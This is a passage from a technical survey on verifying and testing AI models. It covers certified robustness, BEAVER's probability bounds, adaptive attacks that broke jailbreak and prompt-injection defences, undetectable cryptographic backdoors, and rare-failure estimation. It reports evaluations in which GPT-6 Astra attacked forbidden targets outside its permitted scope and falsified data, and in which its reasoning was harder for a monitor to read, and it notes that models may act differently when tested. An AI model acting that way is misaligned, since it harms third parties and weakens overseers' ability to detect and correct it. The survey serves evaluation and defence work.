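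Duong, Le and Nguyen, whose group develops NeuralSAT, are working towards an abstract domain for large GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (September 2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite. An abstract domain is a family of sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's values.

Another line of work certifies text against changes to the training data instead of the prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) starts from a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data and picks the answer with the most votes. One altered training example affects only one model, so it can change the gap between the top two answers by at most two votes. If the top answer leads by 2k + 1 votes, k alterations cannot change the result. A lead of 60 votes to 35 is therefore safe against any 12 alterations.

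That rule suits a single answer better than a long text, where changing one token alters the probabilities of all the later ones and many changes in wording are harmless. The paper therefore also considers a weaker property, that no such manipulation can move the text into a predefined set of harmful outputs.

### Verifying a small filter instead

A developer can also leave the language model unverified and verify a small classifier that screens its inputs. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, is based on this idea and grew out of *NLP verification*, a study by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025). One of the benchmark's two classifiers detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other detects medical queries.

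Each classifier has 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters. Its input is a vector of 30 numbers, which a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, helps produce from a sentence. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with changed characters or words and had another language model write paraphrases. They took the smallest box containing all the resulting vectors. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

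Verifiers had 20 seconds for each of 1,080 such properties, and α,β-CROWN failed on at most three. The proofs are deterministic and take little computation, but they cover only the last step. Nobody verified Sentence-BERT, so a new paraphrase could land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain vectors of sentences with a different meaning, for which the verified answer would be wrong.

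### Bounding the probability of a bad response

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does not need to bound attention because it fixes the prompt, which leaves no uncertainty in the network's input. The output is still uncertain, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER bounds the total probability of all acceptable responses to the prompt, using a separate program, called an oracle, to decide whether a response is acceptable.

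BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished one and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When a response is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. The total probability of the accepted responses is a lower bound on the probability that the oracle accepts the model's response, and 1 minus the total for the rejected ones is an upper bound.

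Suppose the accepted responses so far have a total probability of 50% and the rejected ones 20%. The true probability of an acceptable response is then between 50% and 80%, because the remaining 30% is unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 90%, so BEAVER could already certify this prompt as risky. The method is branch and bound applied to outputs instead of inputs. They also prove that BEAVER resolves everything above a given probability in the fewest runs possible for a method that extends one partial response per run.

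They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure:

- For privacy, the oracle rejects a response that contains any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked archive of the company Enron.
- For code, it rejects completions that match a set of rules for insecure C and C++.
- For toxicity, it rejects text to which Detoxify, a trained classifier, gives a score of 0.5 or more.

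Each task had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary test request with instructions designed to provoke a failure. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe, or did not certify either way.

| Model | Toxicity: risky, safe, open | Insecure code: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54, 142, 104 | 103, 54, 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281, 1, 18 | 117, 59, 124 |
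| Qwen2.5-14B | 262, 0, 38 | 120, 19, 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93, 74, 133 | 97, 57, 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279, 1, 20 | 155, 25, 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. The prompts were adversarial, so the counts do not describe ordinary use.

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a baseline that draws random responses, with fewer than a quarter as many model runs. This comparison understates what sampling can do, because the baseline also had to produce deterministic bounds. It could therefore only add up the probabilities of the responses it had drawn, and most 32-token responses have tiny probabilities. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER's bounds imply that at least 76% of responses were toxic on average. At that rate, a few dozen random samples would establish with very high confidence that the rate is far above 10%.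 BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds for a prompt have no sampling error.

Wadhwa and colleagues also combine the two kinds of guarantee. They draw prompts at random, certify each one, and estimate the share of all such prompts on which a model is risky. With 95% confidence, each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the adversarial privacy prompts.

They also used BEAVER to check whether the answers of two reasoning models follow from the reasoning written before them. In the coding task, when the model had drafted secure code in its reasoning, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

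The main limitation is that responses could have at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. If a model gave every token in its most likely response a probability of 90%, the whole response would have a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens but about 10⁻²³ at 500. BEAVER stops extending partial responses once their probability falls to 0.1% (1% for privacy), so it would leave nearly all long answers unresolved. The bounds also hold only for the standard sampling setting (temperature 1), and computing them requires access to the model's probabilities.

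### Proofs that use an understanding of the mechanism

The verifiers described so far do not use any knowledge of the algorithm a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that algorithm from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an understanding to shorten proofs. The paper proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, instead of its robustness around one example.

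The 151 small transformers in the study were trained to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, with no ReLUs and no normalisation. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets the most attention, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and the layer copies whatever it attends to.

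The longest proof uses none of this and runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. A shorter one relies on attention producing a weighted average, so the result for a complicated sequence lies between the results for simpler ones. For example, the model must be right on the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12 if it is right on both the sequences ending in 12 that contain only 40, 12 and 5 and those ending in 12 that contain only 40, 12 and 9. A proof then needs to consider only three different numbers at a time, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power or more.

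Even shorter proofs use the fact that small numbers get almost no attention. They make a single worst-case assumption about all numbers far below the maximum. The table shows the average results.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
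| The same without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Attention scores also approximated more cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the full check and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces computation by only a factor of 16 and loses 25 points. That is a poor tradeoff for a vocabulary of 64, but the reduction would be far greater for a vocabulary of 50,000.

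The "mean+diff" trick deals with the same loss of correlation as in the attention example. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (z − y), with y between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 11 = −11. Moving the −y from the second term into the first cancels y and gives the true minimum, −1. Whoever writes the proof has to know which terms vary with y and which barely do, and they learned this by studying the mechanism.

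The proof has to use the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. In these models, one pattern in the matrix of attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole matrix with that pattern causes little error. To reduce computation further, Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that make up the scores separately, and then had to assume the worst about how the leftover errors combine. The real errors largely cancel, but a worst-case bound has to add them all up, as interval bounds do in wide layers. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

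Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would not be proofs. They also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. They knew that the layer copies numbers, but apparently did not understand well enough how its weights do so.

In later work, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to score explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. It lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* instead checks whether a finding about a model's internals on one input still holds for every nearby input. This extends verification to larger models, but it gives up the claim about all inputs that made the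 original proofs interesting.

### Computing the bound and stating the property

There are two obstacles to verifying a large language model, and progress on one doesn't remove the other. The first is computing a useful bound. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) notes that solvers and set-based methods still handle only small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Progress on image classifiers since 2017 gives this prediction some support, although the proofs for VGG-16, the largest of these classifiers, establish little about robustness at the usual perturbation radii.

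Sceptics can point to compounding errors, which ruined Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs even for a model with a single layer. Faster hardware lets a verifier examine more cases, but it doesn't tighten the bound on any of them. BEAVER works on models with 70 billion parameters, but only because it considers one prompt at a time. For proofs over a whole set of inputs, the sceptics currently have the better evidence. Training language models to be verifiable might change that, as it did for image classifiers, but it would probably reduce their accuracy.

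The second obstacle is specifying the property to be proved. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. They respond that every evaluation has to settle on some test. Benchmarks and red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour) rely on the same tests, so a proof based on one is no weaker in this respect.

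That comparison with other evaluations is fair, but people tend to trust a proof more than a benchmark score, and an adversary can look for gaps in the oracle. The privacy oracle searches for exact email addresses, so it would presumably miss an address written with "at" instead of the @ sign. A toxicity certificate describes Detoxify's scores, including Detoxify's mistakes. Even robustness to rewording depends on a list of changes that someone has judged to preserve meaning, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* says that no adequate mathematical model of such changes exists yet.

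The second obstacle disappears when the requirement is narrow enough to write down exactly, such as "the response contains none of these 3,294 strings". Only the computation remains, and BEAVER has managed it for that property, one prompt at a time and for responses of up to 16 tokens.

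## What does a failed search for counterexamples show?

Since no verifier can yet prove much about a large language model, developers mostly look for bad behaviour and report how much they found. Finding none could mean that the model is safe or that they searched badly. The difference is easiest to study in image classifiers, because researchers have attacked them for more than a decade and can compare some of the results with proofs.

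### How an attack works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a correctly classified image, often with a little random noise added, and repeats one update:

```
x′  ←  clip( x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′)) )
```

The gradient ∇L of the network's loss L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by a step η in the direction that increases the loss. If a value is then more than ε from the original, "clip" moves it back to the edge of the allowed range.

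*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses a radius of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 100 iterations by default. A colour value of 100 could rise to 108 in four steps and would stay there unless its gradient changed sign. The other 96 steps matter because the best direction for one value depends on all the others. PGD can also get stuck where no small step increases the loss, so attackers often restart it from several random points.

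An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 3 on some image, which gives a loss of about 0.05. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but the loss becomes log(1 + e⁻³⁰⁰), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so PGD can't change the image, even though the network is exactly as vulnerable to attack as before.

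*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks to avoid such accidents. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second uses the same method to aim for particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of two differences between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest image that the network classifies differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

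Croce and Hein reran the evaluations of published classifiers. One ImageNet classifier's robust accuracy fell from the reported 35.09% to 28.3%, while a CIFAR-10 classifier's fell only from 73.27% to 72.91%.

### Why attacks and proofs give such different numbers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best accuracy that has survived further attacks is 73.71%, for a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that scores 93.68% on clean images. For ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 30 robust models on the leaderboard. They average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack, where the best reach about 60%.

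The best certified accuracy reported earlier for a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 35.49%, 38 points below RobustBench's best. Comparing De Palma's teacher and student, which share an architecture, helps explain the difference.

| CIFAR-10 network, radius 8/255 | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | Unknown |
| De Palma's teacher, trained against attacks | 78.16% | 41.62% | None of 500 images |
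| De Palma's student, trained for proofs | 55.13% | 36.80% | About 35% |

The largest drop in accuracy under attack, 32 points, is between the first two networks. Neither was built to be provable, so the drop must come from differences in size, architecture, data and training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, added 300 million synthetic images to their training data. Training for proofs lowers the student's accuracy under attack by another five points, and the proofs miss at most about two more. Most of the 38-point gap therefore comes from the difference between a very large training effort and a modest one. Nobody knows how much certified training would gain from the same effort.

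For networks trained to be verified, loose bounds explain almost none of the gap. On the network with 35.49% certified accuracy, the verifier timed out on 1.34% of images, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. But loose bounds are also why developers have to train such networks differently. If a verifier could bound the RobustBench network tightly, that network's certified accuracy might be far higher than 35%.

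Weak attacks could also explain some of the gap, because 73.71% is only an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy, but the evidence suggests that they explain little. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack lowered the top conventional network's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to assemble new combinations of attacks, which typically changed the scores of leading models by less than 0.2 points. However, most of these attacks follow gradients in similar ways, so they could all miss the same failures.

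### Defences that fell to adapted attacks

Researchers used to be too quick to treat failed attacks as evidence that a model was robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless to an attacker, often without their designers noticing. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

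Suppose a defence rounds every colour value before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get its output, but computed the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

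Adversarial training held up much better. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early edition of the leaderboard from about 2020, still listed a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the 2018 network that established the method. It listed four other defences at between 0% and 1.35%. One of these had a clean accuracy of 93.79% and a robust accuracy of 0.26%, practically the same as an undefended network.

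By 2020, most researchers knew that they should adapt their attacks to the defence, but doing it well proved difficult. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they tested, even though the designers had tried to adapt their attacks. They chose the defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that a designer's own failed attack is poor evidence that a defence is robust, even if the designer knows the problem and is trying to avoid it.

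Evaluation practice changed in response. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which says that researchers should adapt their attacks, use several kinds and check that each has converged. An attack with access to the weights should do better than one without it, so if it does worse, something is probably blocking the gradients. *Auto-ART* runs a check of this kind before its main tests.

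RobustBench instead restricts which networks can enter, because its maintainers consider adaptive evaluations valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise. A network must have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying an image.

AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some entries. MeanSparse, an add-on from 2024, replaces a network's internal values with their average whenever they are close to it, which creates flat regions much like those from rounding. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using the 2018 trick for rounding lowered the score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the attack lowered it to 42.25%. RobustBench now also lists the lower figures, but Bunzel's survey still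 gives 75.28% for its most robust CIFAR-10 model.

### Can a program adapt the attack?

If adapting an attack to a defence takes an expert weeks, most defences will never face an adapted attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that searches through combinations of attacks, losses and ways to bypass parts of a defence. On ten of the 24 defences tested, it found 3% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. So AutoAttack was adequate for many of these defences but badly overestimated the robustness of a few.

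Language models can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the research code of published defences and asked them to break each one. The most successful agent broke 21% of the defences. Another broke 13% of them but 75% of a set of cleaned-up exercises, which suggests that messy code was a large part of the difficulty. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so agents using today's models would probably do considerably better.

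Defences for language models have followed the same pattern as those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

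Developers now use automated attackers both to train their models and to test them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated prompt injections hidden in outside material. An attacker that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of its fixed set of jailbreaks, a sensible precaution against testing only what the model has already learned to resist.

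Such figures depend heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, its prompt injections would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that resisted 99.4% of independent attempts would still fail at least once in 15 attempts about 9% of the time.

### Coverage

Software engineers also judge how thorough a search was by measuring what share of a program's code the tests have run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never reaches. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of units that at least one test input has activated above some threshold. Coverage-guided testing modifies existing inputs and keeps the modified versions that activate new units.

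The small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the weakness of this measure. The single input x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0 activates both units, so one test achieves 100% coverage. The output is 1, so the test would pass if the property were y < 1.9, yet that property fails at x1 = 1. A line of ordinary code often handles one particular situation, but a unit contributes to the outputs for many inputs, and whether those outputs are right depends on the unit's exact value and on the other units.

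Finer measures divide each unit's range into sections or count combinations of active units. But there are usually far too many combinations to cover, as with branch and bound.

The experimental evidence on neuron coverage is mostly unfavourable too. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) modified standard attacks to aim for higher coverage as well. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards fewer classes. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that earlier successes of coverage-guided testing probably came from its search for adversarial inputs, not from the coverage. High neuron coverage is therefore no reason to put more trust in a failed search.

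### Searching for bad behaviour in language models

Developers now rely on behavioural evaluations when they decide whether to release a language model. They put the model in many test situations and count how often it does something it shouldn't. OpenAI writes that its alignment evaluations made it "confident in still deploying" Astra, even though the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

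The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra for one specific failure in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which the tested model faces a hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, its earlier attempts have failed, and somebody appears to have left internet access on. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the computers, websites and people. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run. It switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful hacking, to measure the model's own behaviour.

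In 29% of runs, Astra tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. AISI then took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early tests and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

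A single such run is a counterexample to the claim that Astra always stays within its instructions. The 29% rate is harder to interpret. It does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to provoke the behaviour. We also learn less from five runs of one scenario than we would from five separate scenarios. And some runs ended while Astra was still having trouble creating a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

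The system card reports an earlier version of the same evaluation, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI later made the simulation more realistic and improved its methods in other ways. The two rates may not count exactly the same actions, but they suggest that the result depends strongly on the details of the test.

Astra appeared safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test of a similar failure, but more dangerous in AISI's test. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding infrastructure. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Both tests concern attacks on forbidden targets during hard hacking exercises, so even a small change of setting can reverse a comparison. OpenAI warns that zero attacks on two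 planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

OpenAI also ran a broader search that was not designed to provoke failures. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, and used a monitoring model to flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). These tasks are much closer to real use than AISI's scenarios, at least within OpenAI. But the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra's lower rate could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

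Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This is one reason Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not treat Astra's low rate of falsifying data (17 of 10,000 runs) as substantial evidence about its alignment.

AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents, including one in which a model attacked real targets during AISI's own tests. This is a good way to check whether a known failure persists. It is less useful for finding failures that nobody has seen yet, and AISI calls finding those "an urgent and open technical question", as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody has a measure of how much of the space of situations this kind of search leaves unexplored.

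Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same weakness, since a model that fails a task might succeed with more time or better tools. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a later version of Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that AISI considers this result a minimum estimate of the model's abilities.

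### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

In principle, a search can miss every counterexample in a model, no matter how clever the searcher is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest developer could use digital signatures to build a model where this happens. A digital signature is a string of numbers that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

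The developer trains an ordinary classifier and adds a component that reads part of the input, such as the least significant digits of the colour values, as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. The developer can make tiny changes to any image so that it contains a valid signature, so every image has a counterexample close by. Anyone without the key who found an input on which the altered network differs from the original would have forged a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Tests that only run the network on chosen inputs would therefore give the same results for the altered network as for the original, and its empirical robust accuracy could be high even though its true robust accuracy was zero.

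Someone with access to the weights might notice the extra component. But for some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has both the weights and the training data. That result depends on a further cryptographic assumption, and nobody has extended it to the kinds of network used today.

A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored network as robust, because the network isn't robust. But the verifier probably wouldn't find the counterexample either, so it would run out of time and return "unknown", as it does for most networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify.

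Users may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that relies on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control. In a simplified version, the correct answer is a linear function of the input with no constant term. For a suspicious input x, the user draws a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The attacker may have chosen x, but could not have planted a signature in x + r or r, provided both look like ordinary random inputs. If the model is wrong on 1% of such inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the procedure with new draws makes an error very unlikely.

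The method also works for polynomials and for some other functions with a known structure. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the correct labels for photographs or the right answers to questions in English. For models that do these tasks, a buyer who doesn't trust the developer therefore has neither a reliable search nor a proven way to remove the backdoor.

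## How small a failure rate can be established?

Random testing puts an upper limit on how often a model fails, unlike a search for failures that finds none, however thorough. If n independent random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the calculation given earlier. A developer therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a million, and about 3 billion to support one in a billion.

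### What random tests can support

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion queries a day would still produce about 1,000 failures a day. Supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests. The 3 in the formula is −ln(0.05), and at 99.9% confidence it becomes −ln(0.001), or 6.9, so cutting the chance of a wrong claim 50-fold takes only 2.3 times as many tests.

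Tests that include failures also give a bound. For k failures in n tests, it is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

```
Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ  =  0.05,      summing over i = 0, …, k
```

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. One failure in 1,000 tests gives a bound of about 0.47%, compared with 0.30% for no failures. The developer has to choose n before testing, because someone who stops when the results look good will too often claim too low a rate. If the developer retrains the model to remove the failure, the result is a new model, and the count starts again at zero.

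The bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the grading program misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it also raises a false alarm on one good answer in 10,000, then 3 million tests produce about 300 false alarms that somebody has to examine.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose 3 million tests consist of 3,000 prompts, each in 1,000 different wordings. If the wordings of a prompt mostly pass or fail together, the tests provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent ones would, which is only enough to establish a failure rate below one in a thousand.

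The most fragile assumption is that real queries follow the same distribution as the tests. Suppose some trick always makes a model fail, but only one test prompt in 10 million contains it. It would probably never appear in 3 million tests. If someone then publishes the trick and one prompt in 10,000 contains it, the failure rate from this trick rises 1,000-fold with no change to the model. New tools, languages or customers can also shift the distribution without bad intent. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give such shifts as one reason to study failures too rare to show up in training.

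### The precedent of flight software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Requirements for life-critical software, such as flight control, have typically allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for this would take. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means one failure in about 10 billion hours. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

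They also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version errs on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will err together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence would predict.

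Butler and Finelli's strongest point is that testing can't justify the independence assumption in the cases where it matters. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. The engineers would then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

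Language models are easier to test because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that expensive hardware would rarely allow more than ten. They conceded that testing can work for a system that is slow in use but quick to test. On 1,000 copies, 3 billion queries of one second each would take 35 days. For agents that work for an hour per task, 3 million tests would take 125 days and 3 billion would take 342 years. These figures exclude the time needed to check the answers, which Butler and Finelli say often exceeds the running time.

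### Making failures more common

Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than bounding it. With n samples and a failure rate of p, the relative error of the measured rate is about 1/√(np), so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a rate of one in a million, that means about 100 million samples. Rare-event methods reduce this number by deliberately producing failures and correcting the estimate accordingly.

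Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose failing prompts have a total probability of one in a million under p and 10% under q, and that q raises the probability of each by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 1/100,000, and the expected average over all samples, counting non-failures as zero, is one in a million. About 900 samples would be enough to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

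Wu and Hilton tested the method on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular token as the next one when given random text of a defined kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They measured the true rates by running 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of text, then picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

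Two versions of importance sampling beat the methods discussed below, which extrapolate from internal activations. The first makes individual input tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target token's score, and it worked better on the smaller models. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs. It can take combinations of tokens into account, and it worked better on the larger models.

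The main danger of importance sampling is that it returns zero if it never finds a failing input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's scores had made the problem look less serious because, before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which are unknown in a real application. A model with one of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier would also get an estimate of zero, since no feasible search finds its trigger.

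Multilevel splitting estimates a small failure probability in stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of 10%. At each stage, the method keeps the tenth of its samples that come closest to failing, copies them, and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that moves a copy back below the cutoff for that tenth. If the samples within each stage were independent, 10% accuracy would take about 5,400 samples per stage, or 32,000 altogether. In practice it takes more, because the copies resemble one another.

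Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019. Splitting is harder to apply to text, which does not vary in small steps, so Parulekar and Liu vary the activations just before the model's last layer. They fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and sample from it. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, their estimates were centred closer to the true rates than any other method's, but the errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low, especially for hexadecimal text, because the tails of the fitted distribution did not match those of the actual activations.

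The ranking of these methods depends on whether underestimates or overestimates matter more. Wu and Hilton measure the error of an estimate q of a true rate p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. By this measure, splitting lost to a method that systematically overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu weighted both kinds of error about equally, splitting won on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Overestimating is usually safer when deciding whether to release a model.

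Even the "true" rates are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion would appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate is uncertain by roughly 50%.

### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

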